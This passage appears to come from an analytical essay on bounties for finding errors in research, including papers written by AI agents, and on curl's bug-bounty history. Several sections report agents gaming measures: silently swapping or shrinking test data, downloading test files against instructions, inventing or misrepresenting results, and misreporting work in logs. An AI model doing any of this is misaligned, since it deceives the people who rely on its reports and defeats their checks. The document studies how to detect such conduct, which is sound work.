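By this count, 16% of the comments with votes were false alarms, close to the 17% that Bianchi and colleagues found. The agreement may be a coincidence, because users chose which comments to vote on and nobody knows what they thought of the other 97.5%. Another 13% of the comments with votes were trivial or unreasonable, so a hunter with decent precision can still waste a lot of an author's time.

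### Errors planted by language models

In most of these tests, a language model planted the errors. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this may favour language models in the search for errors, because the planted errors may be ones they notice easily. In their own procedure, one model proposes errors and another removes those it doesn't recognise as genuine, so a mistake that language models generally fail to recognise is unlikely to get into the test.

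Suppose language models readily recognise half of the errors that scientists make. A hunter finds 80% of those and 20% of the rest, so its true recall is 50%. If the test contains only the recognisable half, its measured recall will be 80%. Adding more papers will not correct this, and having people check that each planted error is valid will not reveal it. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their errors and found 33 valid, but that does not show which kinds of error their test left out.

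Planted errors can also be easy to find because they contradict the rest of the paper. When a model changes 14 galaxies to 140 in the abstract, the correct number still appears elsewhere, and comparing the two reveals the error. A scientist who makes a mistake early on will usually carry it through the whole paper. Reinhart and Rogoff's text, for example, could agree with their spreadsheet and still be wrong, because the spreadsheet contained the mistake. Xi and colleagues reduced this problem by letting the model rewrite several passages to support one error, and by discarding errors that the model could find itself.

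Knowing its own habits does not seem to help a model much in finding errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro planted the machine-learning errors for Zubeldia and colleagues, but it found only 11% of them when asked for an ordinary referee report, far fewer than GPT-5.5 or Claude. This result does not rule out habits that all the models share.

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 29 errors that people had made in equations or proofs, in 26 mathematics and computer science papers. All were serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. A single call to the model found more than half. Using detailed instructions from Zubeldia and colleagues, the same model found 45% of the planted mathematical errors in astrophysics and 62% in machine learning, so the real errors were not obviously harder to find. But 29 errors are very few, and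 people had already found all of them. Some of the corrections may also have been in the model's training data.

### Scanning the literature

A few groups have gone beyond tests and tried to find errors in the published literature. Steve Newman started The Black Spatula Project after a simple arithmetic mistake in a study of black plastic led many people to throw out their kitchen utensils. Its open group of volunteers wants to find out how many errors language models can detect, how serious those errors are, and which models and prompts work best. YesNoError, a similar project, raised money through a cryptocurrency and planned to let holders of the currency choose which papers to check first.

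*Nature* reported in March 2025 that the Black Spatula Project had analysed about 500 papers and YesNoError more than 37,000. YesNoError published its findings on its website, many before a person had checked them. Nick Brown, who studies research integrity at Linnaeus University in Sweden, looked at 40 papers it had flagged and found 14 false alarms. One type of false alarm was a figure reported as missing when it was in the paper. The Black Spatula Project approached authors privately, and Newman described finding experts to check the alleged errors as its main bottleneck. Developers have replaced the models of early 2025 several times since, so these numbers are a poor guide to what either project could do now.

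Some checks do not need a language model. FQxI's *The AI Paper Proofers* mentions that a tool for checking statistics has existed for more than a decade, and quotes Cyril Labbé's advice not to use a language model for every problem. SKEPTHICAL uses ordinary code to add up the numbers in a table.

The largest scans have looked for a single kind of error. Columbia University researchers used AI to look for invented references in 2.5 million biomedical papers. They checked 97.1 million references and concluded that 4,046, or about one in 24,000, were probably fake, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. When fakes are this rare, even a very accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one genuine reference in 10,000, it would raise about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the number of fakes reported.

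The team validated its method on 500 records, but the value of this test depends on which records they were. If they were references that the system had flagged, 500 is plenty to estimate its precision. If they were ordinary references and the system made no mistakes on them, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.6%, which would mean more than half a million false alarms in the full scan. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, called the findings serious but said that considerable details about the methods were missing (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

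### Papers written by agents

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on papers written by research agents, either with planted errors or with experts checking the flags. Human scientists wrote, or very likely wrote, all the papers in the tests above. The closest is the experiment by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah described earlier, in which a language model that saw only the agents' papers did barely better than guessing. It covered only a few kinds of flaw, and the model had to classify papers rather than point to an error.

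High recall on planted errors may not carry over to papers written by agents, because agents can make errors that don't show in the text. Xi and colleagues required every error in FLAWS to be detectable from the paper itself, which is fair to whoever has to find it. The error in the paper that reported only the best of 20 useless configurations would not meet that requirement, and SKEPTHICAL could check all the paper's equations, numbers and citations without finding anything wrong.

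## What the error hunter is allowed to see

Hunters who see only the paper can't find errors that leave no trace in it. The material they are allowed to see therefore limits the share of errors they can find, and neither a better model nor a larger bounty can raise that limit.

### Four levels of access

In the 20-configuration example, a hunter who sees only the paper has nothing to object to. Seeing the code as well helps little, because the winning program does what the paper describes. A leftover script that launched all 20 runs would be a clue, but the agent may not have published it.

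A hunter who has the code and data can rerun the experiment. This will usually expose the gain as noise, but it can't show whether the agent searched for a lucky result or got one on its only attempt. The hunter can tell from the run log, which lists the other 19 configurations.

The other kinds of error become visible earlier:

| Kind of error | Where a hunter can usually first see it | What further access adds |
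|---|---|---|
| Slip | The code, or the paper if two of its figures disagree | Data reveal miscopied values and how much the result changes |
| Faulty analysis | The paper if it describes the method fully, otherwise the code | Data show how much a better method would change the result |
| Conclusion that the data cannot support | The paper | The log may contain contrary results that the paper omits |
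| Gamed measure | The run log | Fresh data show that the result fails, but not why |

Reinhart and Rogoff's wrong row range, for example, was visible only in their spreadsheet, which is code and data in one file.

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) includes a checklist for comparing an agent's report with its files. The checker confirms, for example, that every parameter matches the program and every experimental value matches the raw results. These checks are useful for catching slips, but the paper about the winning configuration would pass them because everything it mentions is in the files.

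Access to code doesn't settle every complaint either. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports a test of 20 complaints by an AI auditor about code that counted as correct. The researchers took inputs from the complaints and compared the code's output with that of a reference program. The outputs differed for two complaints and agreed for nine. The other nine yielded no valid input, so the test could neither confirm nor refute them.

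### What logs and code add

Luo and colleagues' experiment covered three failures besides choosing among results by their test scores: picking favourable benchmarks (standard data sets for comparing methods), letting test data leak into training, and reporting whichever metric looks best. They invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that no model could have seen it in training.

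To detect leakage, the researchers secretly flipped the labels of 20 or 30% of the test examples. A program that has learned the true rule will be marked wrong on the flipped examples, so it should not score much above 80 or 70% unless it has seen the test labels. The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97 and 100% in four of its 20 runs, although it had not seen the test labels. In some runs it had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own data set, and the finished papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed it in neither paper. A reader of such a paper sees an excellent score and would have to check the code to find that the program never loads the full test set.

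Luo and colleagues then assembled 200 projects for each failure, half of them flawed, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, which ones had the flaw. The table gives the percentage it flagged, first from the paper alone and then with logs and code:

| Failure | Flawed projects flagged | Sound projects flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable benchmarks | 67 → 87 | 52 → 42 |
| Data leakage | 47 → 83 | 56 → 22 |
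| Misleading metrics | 42 → 76 | 44 → 29 |
| Selection by test score | 32 → 67 | 25 → 27 |
| All four | 47 → 78 | 44 → 30 |

When given only the papers, the model flagged flawed and sound projects at nearly the same rate, so its verdict was almost useless. Logs and code helped most with leakage, which a hunter can see directly in how a program splits its data. The table doesn't separate the effect of the logs from that of the code.

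A false-alarm rate of 30% is still high. If one project in ten had a given flaw, then in every hundred projects the model would flag about 8 of the 10 flawed ones and 27 of the 90 sound ones, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. Leakage and misleading metrics were rare or absent in the agents' own work, so the researchers inserted them by hand. For leakage, they also edited the logs to match the altered code, which made the test easier than catching a producer who edits the logs to hide the flaw.

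### Finding an error in a long log

Newer models do much better with a full record, provided that they can find the relevant part of it. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, describe a research agent that saves its code, data and reasoning after every step. They took 50 claims from its final report on classifying stars, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked an auditor built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find the false ones. They measured success by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 only if both are perfect. The auditor scored 0.97 with the full record and 0.27 with the report alone. (Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so without the record the auditor must have missed most of the false claims.)

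The researchers made each false claim contradict the record, so the test measures how well an auditor can check claims against evidence, not whether the research was sound.

Auditors did worse on the records of two other agents, even when those records contained the evidence. One altered report gave a data set's coverage as 58.7% instead of 44.3%, and three of six auditors missed the change because the summary they read only pointed to another file with the true figure. Another altered report left out a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose and evaluate its model. All three auditors missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. This is close to the 20-configuration problem.

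People, too, need help with such records. In a small experiment, Queen and colleagues gave eight people an hour to find errors planted in an agent's paper. The four who had only the paper and code found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four, who also had the full record and an AI auditor they could question about it, found an average of 3.5. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the record from that of the auditor, but few people could have read the record unaided in an hour.

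In *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026), 17 AI researchers marked violations of research integrity in 60 agent logs, which averaged 797 steps. At a minute a step, one log would take over 13 hours to read, slightly more than the four reviewers of a NeurIPS paper spend on it in total. The paper's detector uses two models from different companies. One reads the log in segments and proposes violations, and the other checks the evidence for each and looks for omissions. Against the researchers' annotations, the detector had 87% precision and 83% recall. Its true recall may be lower, because violations that both it and the researchers missed aren't counted.

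The detector reported violations in 299 of another 300 logs, about 13 per log. More than half of these violations were misreported work or inflated contributions, which a hunter can often establish only by comparing the write-up with what the agent did. On one set of machine-learning tasks, the researchers had left the test files accessible and told the agents not to use them to develop their methods. The detector flagged 88% of those runs for exploiting test cases or gaming the scoring.

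A hunter who can see the log can also intervene before the research is finished. When Siow and colleagues had a model monitor 60 runs and report violations to the agents as they worked, the average number of violations left at the end fell from 14.9 to 9.4. The same model helped count the violations afterwards, so some of the improvement may come from agents learning what that model flags.

### Reviewers who had already done the research

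The reviewers in the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* had knowledge that no log could provide. The investigators took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, and extra computing for experiments. The agents repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. A lead author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version as if for a conference. Both reviewers chose to reject, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

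The paper that scored 1 concerned prior-fitted networks, models that classify the rows of a new table without further training. Such a model can fail without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The question was how to design an alarm for this that uses the model's internal signals. The agent tried several signals, found that none worked better than existing methods, and argued that no such alarm could exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

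An outside hunter could have made the same objection. The agent's own AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, pointed out that six failed statistics do not establish a general result. But Nguyen also had reason to think the conclusion was false, because he and his co-authors had built an alarm of this kind.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, explain how it works. They briefly retrain the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the new data while staying correct on a few familiar, labelled examples. If the new data resemble the familiar ones, these two goals conflict and the error on the familiar examples stays high. If the new data are different, the conflict largely disappears and the error falls, which sets off the alarm. Across 14 data sets, it matched or beat 15 existing methods at detecting harmful changes. (The alarm needs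 checking too. For the main comparison, its inventors chose a training setting with the help of data that they knew had changed, which a user would not have. They say that their limit on false alarms does not cover this procedure.)

Much of the reviewers' other knowledge was ordinary expertise. Nguyen recognised the agent's alternative method as a version of two published ones. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, knew that the harmful behaviour the agent had failed to produce is hard to elicit, and blamed the failure on the agent's small, home-made training sets. A specialist hired for a red team might have noticed both. An outsider would have lacked only the unpublished results, which may also have biased the reviewers towards their own approach.

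Unlike Nguyen's review, the log of the failed search shows that the agent had dismissed all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never tried a new one, although it had more than 100 hours left. That makes its claim of impossibility look much weaker. The investigators also found that a subordinate agent had invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agent caught all five cases, so none of those results appeared in the final papers.

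### Running the work again

Agents produce logs as they work and can't refuse to share them, but their operators can. The investigators in the case studies initially withheld one agent's paper and logs because the human study behind them was still unpublished.

The greater advantage is that a hunter can run the agent again. Luo and colleagues asked Agent Laboratory 1,000 times to choose four data sets from a list of 20, shuffling the list each time. In 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four on the list. An agent choosing at random would do that once in 4,845 attempts on average. A hunter who read only one log would have seen four data sets and perhaps a sensible reason for choosing them, but would have needed the repeated runs to discover that their position in the list mattered.

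A hunter can also restore an agent to its state before a mistake, which is impossible with a human team because people can't choose to forget what they have seen. An auditor working on one of DiscoveryAgent's projects traced some suspiciously convenient predictions to a file of test data that the agent had downloaded against instructions. The researchers restored the state saved at the end of the fifth round, blocked the download and let the agent continue.

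Changing only the random seed is a weaker check than it sounds. Suppose half the variance in the 20-configuration example comes from the seed and half from which examples happen to be in the test set. Call the two parts of the measured gain $s$ and $t$. The agent selected a high total, so on average each part supplies half of it:

$$E[t \mid s+t=1.87]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)+\mathrm{Var}(t)}\times 1.87\approx 0.93.$$

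A new seed replaces $s$ but does not change $t$, so ten reruns on the old test data will still show an average gain of about 0.93 points, with a standard error across seeds of $\sqrt{0.5/10}\approx 0.22$. The useless configuration's gain then appears to be more than four standard errors above zero. More seeds would make it look even more certain, so the hunter needs new test data.

Rerunning a final program is often cheap, but rerunning the agent means paying for the research again. Each agent run in the case studies used about $1,000 to $3,000 of credit, not counting the computing for experiments. The correction by Gunsilius and colleagues depends on how often an agent picks the same analysis, and an agent that picks it 5% of the time will do so only about five times in 100 reruns. At the case studies' rates, the 100 reruns would cost about $100,000 to $300,000, far more than ERROR's 2,500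 francs a paper. At AutoResearchClaw's $3 to $15 a run, they would cost $300 to $1,500.

The original agent may also be unavailable. Luo and colleagues had to replace one of the models in The AI Scientist v2 because its developer was withdrawing it.

### What a log can leave out

The producer usually controls the log. An operator could delete the 19 failed configurations, or publish a summary written by the agent instead of the full log. To make this harder, the computer that runs the agent could write the log where the agent cannot change it, and the operator could publish a digital fingerprint of the file as soon as the run ends, so that others could detect any later edit.

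But even an unaltered log covers only one run. An operator could start the agent 20 times, have it try one configuration each time, and publish the best run with its complete log. The log would be accurate, but the 1.9 points would still be the best of 20 results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes the same problem in peer review, where a developer can submit many generated papers and mention only those that are accepted. An outsider could rule out such selective reporting only by knowing how many runs took place. Operators might register each run before it starts, or let an auditor see their computing bills.

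Finally, the reasons given in a log may not be the real ones. When Agent Laboratory replaced the supplied data with its own, the reason recorded in its log was that this would allow faster training or prototyping. That may be true, but a language model generated the explanation, and it may not describe what determined the choice. Luo and colleagues suspect that the systems' internal feedback favours shortcuts that score well, and they warn that some misuse may never appear in the logs.

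Reversing the test scores, as they did, is a better way to find out what drives a choice because it does not rely on any stated reason. For a hunter to repeat that test, the operator has to provide the agent itself as well as the log.

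## Payouts, severity grades and the cost of judging reports

An error bounty requires money to reward reports of real errors and time for adjudicators to judge every report, including the false ones. When agents write the reports almost for free, the judging time can grow much faster than the rewards.

### A simple payout model

Suppose a hunter has found a possible error. Preparing a report costs $c$, the bounty is $b$, and the adjudicator will accept the report with probability $p$. The hunter gains on average by filing it if $p>c/b$. With a bounty of $100 and a cost of $1, any report with more than a 1% chance of acceptance is worth filing.

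Let $a$ be the cost of judging one report and $\bar p$ the confirmed rate, which is the average of $p$ over all the reports that hunters file. Adjudicators read $1/\bar p$ reports for each real error, so a confirmed error costs the organiser

$$b+\frac{a}{\bar p}.$$

If judging each report takes three person-hours, confirming one real error takes an average of 20 person-hours when 15% of reports are confirmed, and 60 when 5% are.

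As $c$ approaches zero, so does the break-even chance, and hunters start to file reports they hardly believe in. How much this hurts depends on how many such reports there are. Suppose hunters could file 100 reports with a 50% chance of acceptance, 1,000 with a 5% chance and 10,000 with a 0.5% chance. Each group contains 50 real errors. With a bounty of $100:

| Cost of preparing a report | Reports filed | Real errors | Confirmed rate | Judging hours per real error |
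|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 6 |
| $1 | 1,100 | 100 | 9% | 33 |
| $0.10 | 11,100 | 150 | 1.4% | 222 |

Cheap reports bring in more real errors, but finding each of the last 50 among the false reports takes 600 hours. Cutting the bounty does little to deter false reports. If a report costs ten cents, cutting the bounty from $100 to $10 raises the chance of being right that a reporter needs to break even only from 0.1% to 1%. If reports cost nothing, any bounty makes all of them worth filing.

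A refundable deposit works better. If the hunter pays $d$ with each report and loses it when the adjudicator rejects the report, filing is worthwhile only if $pb-c-(1-p)d>0$, which gives

$$p>\frac{c+d}{b+d}.$$

With a $100 bounty and a $1 cost per report, a $10 deposit raises the break-even chance of success from 1% to 10%. The deposit hardly affects a hunter with a good case. Someone with a 50% chance of success expects to gain $44 instead of $49.

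The organiser should let in some doubtful reports. If a confirmed error is worth $V$ to the organiser, a report is worth judging when $p(V-b)>a$, where $p$ is the chance that the report is confirmed, $b$ is the payout and $a$ is the cost of judging. If judging costs $150 and $V-b$ is $3,000, reports with more than a 5% chance of being confirmed are worth judging. If reports cost nothing to write, a deposit of about $5 will keep out the rest.

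The model assumes that hunters know their chances, but many do not. A hunter who wrongly believes that a worthless report has a 50% chance of success will pay $10 to file it, but will probably stop before doing so 20 times. The model also leaves out rewards other than money, such as public credit for finding an error.

### curl before and after its bounty

We can test this model on software, where error hunting first became easy. curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published detailed figures about the bounty the project started in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties.

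According to Stenberg's *Tag Archives*, a collection of his blog posts, curl received 477 reports in the first five and a half years. Its security team judged the reports and confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) and 92 as ordinary bugs. The average reward was $1,220. Harry Sintonen earned 25 of the 69 rewards.

Judging was a large part of the cost even then. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report occupied three or four of the team's seven members for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. At three person-hours a report, the team spent about 20 hours on each confirmed vulnerability, so judging cost more than the average reward if the team's time was worth over $61 an hour. In later years an outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid the rewards and gave the project 20% of the money for each bounty, perhaps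 $250 to $300 per vulnerability, or $12 to $15 per hour of judging.

Bad reports used to be easy to dismiss, often within minutes. Stenberg noticed that a long, well-written report about a non-existent problem takes much longer to debunk. AI can therefore add to the work of judging reports even as it makes them easier to write.

In 2025 the share of curl's bug reports confirmed as vulnerabilities fell from over 15% to under 5%. At three hours a report, that means more than 60 hours of work per confirmed vulnerability. Most of the team did not work on curl full-time, and some might have had only three hours a week for it, so one bad report could take up all the time a member had that week. The project ended its bounty on 31 January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the notice, which blamed bounties for giving people "too strong incentives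 to find and make up" problems.

Reports dropped off substantially at first, but in March they became more frequent and much better. In his newsletter of 11 April 2026, Stenberg put the rate at a little over double that of 2025. In *High-Quality Chaos*, a post from the same month, he wrote that almost every report now involved AI and that most were of very high quality. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, about 15 to 16% of reports were confirmed. With twice as many reports and three times the confirmed rate, curl was receiving about six times as many reports of real vulnerabilities without paying for any.

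Ending the payments may have contributed to the improvement, but the hunters' tools also improved at about the same time, and curl had moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub in February and back in March. We can't separate these causes with one project's figures. In an informal poll by Stenberg, developers working on Firefox, git, the Linux kernel and many other projects reported the same improvement. curl's decision can't explain the improvement in other projects, so better tools were probably a large part of the cause.

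Money alone does not explain the earlier flood of reports either. In the year before curl dropped its bounty, Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports but did not receive meaningfully more of them. Stenberg suspects that money was a big part of the problem but doesn't know why the problem was worse at curl. A project could learn more by offering rewards for a randomly chosen half of its components and comparing the reports on the two halves.

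### When most of the reports are good

Better reports did not solve curl's problem. In May 2026 Stenberg described more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. At three hours each, that is over 21 hours of judging a week. The team must also repair every confirmed vulnerability and write a public advisory about it, so the organiser's cost per confirmed error should really be

$$b+\frac{a}{\bar p}+f,$$

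where $f$ is the cost of dealing with the error. A higher confirmed rate reduces the second term but not the third.

curl closed its doors to reports for the whole of July 2026, except for customers with paid support contracts. It then changed how it handles the less serious ones. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, announced that from 26 October hunters should report them in public, where anybody can help to judge and fix them. The public can include attackers, and for this reason curl still handles the serious ones privately. Stenberg does not expect the total work to shrink, but hopes that more people will share it.

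By mid-November the project had received more than 50 reports this way, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 14 November 2026. It had also joined a programme in which Anthropic scans important open-source software. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, sorts the 45 findings from the first scan, which gives a useful comparison with earlier reports:

| Reports to curl | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
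|---|---|---|---|
| Paid bounty, first five and a half years | 15% | 19% | 65% |
| Paid bounty, 2025 | Under 5% | No figure | No figure |
| Unpaid reports, earlier in 2026 | 15–16% | About 43% | About 40% |
| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The scan had a lower confirmed rate than the human hunters of 2019, even though 91% of its findings were real defects, compared with about 35% of the early reports. The confirmed rate depends on what a programme agrees to count as well as on how often hunters are right.

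A research bounty would have the same difficulty. In Bianchi and colleagues' scan of machine-learning papers, 83% of the flags that people checked were correct, but only about 9% of correct flags across the collection were likely to be substantive. If a hunter filed every flag and the bounty paid only for substantive errors, about 7.5% of reports would qualify. At three hours a report, judges would spend about 40 hours for each substantive error, even though most of the reports were correct.

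If each of OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts received ten reports, and each report took three hours to judge, one person working full time would need more than ten years to judge them all. Volunteers could not do this much work, so somebody would have to employ adjudicators for a release that large.

### How other programmes changed

The Internet Bug Bounty, which had financed curl's rewards, has cut its payouts and paused. GitHub, which hosts software projects and runs a bounty for flaws in its own service, kept paying but divided its hunters into two groups. For reports made from 27 July 2026, it offers:

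| Severity | Public programme | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A hunter needs one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings to qualify for an invitation. Hunters without a good enough record on HackerOne can file up to four initial reports. GitHub also replaced its payout ranges with a single amount for each severity grade because the ranges left hunters uncertain and made extra work for its staff.

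Google went further and stopped accepting vulnerability reports under the bounty for the open-source software it releases on 1 October 2026, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Google blamed a rise in automated reports, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. It had already warned in March about reports of invented and trivial bugs, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

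By contrast, Stenberg writes that false AI reports to curl have practically disappeared since the spring. Google was paying for reports during those months and curl was not, though hunters could presumably use the same tools on both. The difference fits the payout model, and it is better evidence than curl's history alone because the two programmes overlapped in time. However, they differ in many other ways, including the software they cover and their rules for which reports count.

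Paying for reports still works in some places. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), Kara Sprague says that payouts to researchers rose 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. She expects routine medium-severity bugs to earn less, since companies can find them cheaply themselves. Sprague has a reason to be optimistic about bounties because her company runs them, but predicting lower payouts does not obviously help her sell them.

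Sprague also mentions that more hunters are racing to report the same bugs. Duplicates lower the confirmed rate even when every report is right. If ten people run the same AI system on one paper and all report the same error, a programme that rewards only the first will pay for one report in ten. Duplicates are quicker to judge than new claims if the adjudicator recognises them, but agents can describe one error in many ways.

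Overworked adjudicators may stop checking reports. Nearly half of security teams at organisations with at least 5,000 employees close or postpone reported vulnerabilities without fully verifying them, and blame a lack of time, according to a ProjectDiscovery survey cited in Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Spending less time on each report reduces $a$, but it also leads adjudicators to reject reports of real errors, which discourages the hunters who submit good reports.

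### What severity grades measure

curl uses the same four severity grades as GitHub. Stenberg, in *Category Archives*, explains that the team considers the harm from curl's point of view, because it can't know how each user employs the software. It also compares new cases with recent ones.

Research programmes grade errors by how they affect a paper. In the Red Team Challenge, Lakens and Tiokhin report, the organisers donated $100 for a major issue that might invalidate the paper's inferences, $20 for a minor problem with reproducing the calculations, and $10 for a minor issue that the authors could fix easily. Donations for the 18 issues totalled $660, and five issues were major, so three of the others must have been $20 issues and ten must have been $10 issues. ERROR divides errors into minor, moderate and major.

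These grades combine an error's importance with the work needed to fix it, though the two can differ widely. Reinhart and Rogoff could have corrected the row range in their spreadsheet in seconds, while an imprecise description of a sample might take a day to rewrite and affect nothing. A bounty meant to protect readers should grade errors by their effect on the conclusion, regardless of how hard they are to fix.

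Hunters have good reason to argue for a higher grade. curl used to pay about $500 for a low-severity flaw and $2,500 for a medium one. If a hunter has a 5% chance of persuading the team to raise a grade from low to medium, arguing is worth $100 on average, far more than it costs an agent to write the argument. Stenberg says it is basically unheard of for a hunter to understate a problem. A smaller gap between payouts would reduce the arguing, but it would also give hunters less reason to look for serious errors.

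### What a working exploit settles

A bug hunter can prove that software is vulnerable with an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the developers never meant to allow. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported that a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading data with curl. Tong supplied everything needed to reproduce the attack, and the curl team confirmed the flaw within hours.

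An exploit proves that a flaw is real, but its severity can still be a matter of judgement. The team graded Tong's finding high instead of critical because an attack would need many unlikely conditions, such as an upload of roughly the right size. Nobody disputed another bug, which involved web addresses that begin with a dot. curl fixed it in December 2025 but refused to list it as a vulnerability because it could affect so few people. The bug hunter appealed to MITRE, which oversees the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. MITRE asked curl for an explanation three times and took from February to June 2026 to agree with curl.

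Software developers and bug hunters usually agree that a stranger should not be able to run code on someone else's computer. Research has no comparable outcome that a statistical analysis must never produce, since two defensible analyses can reach different results.

The nearest substitute is a rerun that changes the conclusion. It could work like this:

1. The producer states each main conclusion in a form that a program can test, such as "the new method scores higher on fresh data at the 5% level".
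2. The hunter submits the smallest change to the code or data that corrects the alleged error, with a reason why it is a correction.
3. The adjudicator runs the original and corrected versions.
4. The severity grade depends on the difference: minor if only numbers change, moderate if a secondary conclusion changes, and major if the main one does.

This procedure would have quickly graded the famous row-range mistake in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet as minor. Using the figures from Herndon and his co-authors, correcting it raises average growth at high debt from 0.0% to 0.3%, which leaves the main claim more or less intact. Restoring the omitted years as well raises growth to 1.9%, a major change, but the adjudicator would still have to decide whether omitting them was an error, because a rerun only shows how much a change affects the result.

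Hunters, like producers, could game a rerun. A configuration with a real gain of 1.9 points still fails a single rerun about 40% of the time, so a hunter who reruns it five times and submits only a failure has a probability of $1-0.6^5$, or about 92%, of getting at least one. The adjudicator should therefore run the test, with the number of repetitions fixed in advance. If several hunters challenge the same claim, their reruns should be averaged together, or a sound paper will eventually fail by chance.

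### Which remedies carry over to research

**Deposits** address the cause of the flood most directly, but Stenberg has resisted them for curl. Someone would have to handle international payments, refunds and complaints, and a fee would keep out some people with real findings. This problem grows with the bounty, because larger bounties need larger deposits. If a report costs $1 to produce and the bounty is $5,000, the deposit has to be about $554 for a submitter to break even at a 10% chance of success, and that is a lot for a student. A research programme with smaller rewards could use smaller deposits. It should not let the adjudicator keep the lost deposits, since that would give the adjudicator a reason to reject good reports.

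**Entry by track record** costs honest hunters less. It also takes advantage of the way a few people often find a large share of the problems, as Sintonen did at curl. But a bad record is only a punishment if it is hard to start again. Stenberg complained that people could open a new HackerOne account the following week, and someone with a hundred accounts would have up to 400 trial reports at GitHub. Programmes would therefore have to know who operates each agent.

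Reputation can distort judgement too. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of similar HackerOne reports that received different verdicts. Hunters with higher reputations tended to do better in borderline cases. Their reports may have been better in ways the comparison missed, but hiding hunters' names from adjudicators could prevent any bias. The programme can still use hunters' records to decide who may file reports, then hide those records from adjudicators.

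Requiring a demonstration used to deter careless bug hunters because it took skill and time to make. Stenberg says an agent can now produce one with a prompt or two. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a larger example, in which OpenAI used an automated pipeline to search the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for bugs. The pipeline reproduced 1,700 of 2,300 candidate bugs and built 948 working exploits for about $1,279 each. Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, has historically paid $20,000 for one such exploit.

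Demonstrations that take little effort to produce are still useful, but in the payout model they now do more to raise $p$ and lower $a$ than to raise $c$. The pipeline removed more than half of its candidates before anyone outside OpenAI had to consider them. In research, demonstrations would help in the same way with slips and with gains that disappear on fresh data, but much less with disputed methods and conceptual claims. A programme that required a demonstration with every report would reject some of the most important criticism, including the objection that six failed statistics don't prove an alarm impossible.

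Google now suggests that hunters seek **payment for repairs** through a separate scheme that rewards security improvements to its open-source projects. curl has had little trouble with bad repairs, because about 200 automatic checks run on each proposed change before a person looks at it. Research papers rarely come with tests like these. An agent could supply corrected code, rerun the analysis and revise the text, but the adjudicator would then have to check a new paper instead of one claim. If a claim rests on the best result from 20 useless configurations, there is nothing to repair, and the right response is to withdraw it. A scheme that pays only for repairs would pay nothing for reporting this kind of error.

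A research programme could sensibly start by requiring a rerun for reports of errors in code and numbers, and reserve human judgement for a limited number of methodological objections from hunters with good records. It could ask other hunters for a small deposit. The operator whose agent wrote the paper should pay for the judging, because otherwise every extra paper creates work for someone who gains nothing from it.

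### Letting AI judge the reports

Most of these restrictions would be unnecessary if an AI system could judge reports as easily as another writes them. Zheng and colleagues tested this using a collection of 9,942 public HackerOne reports, 8,542 of them valid. They gave GPT-5 the text of each report in a held-out fifth of the collection and asked whether the report was valid. GPT-5 accepted 91% of the valid reports but rejected only 28% of the invalid ones.

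GPT-5's overall accuracy was 82%, lower than the 86% that accepting every report would have achieved. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model that the researchers had trained on past verdicts, did better, accepting 96% of valid reports and rejecting 43% of invalid ones.

The collection contains far more valid reports than curl ever received, and this hides how little such a filter would help. Take 1,000 reports with a confirmed rate of 5%:

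| Filter | Real errors passed | False reports passed | Judging hours per real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 689 | 48 |
| Trained RoBERTa | 48 | 546 | 37 |

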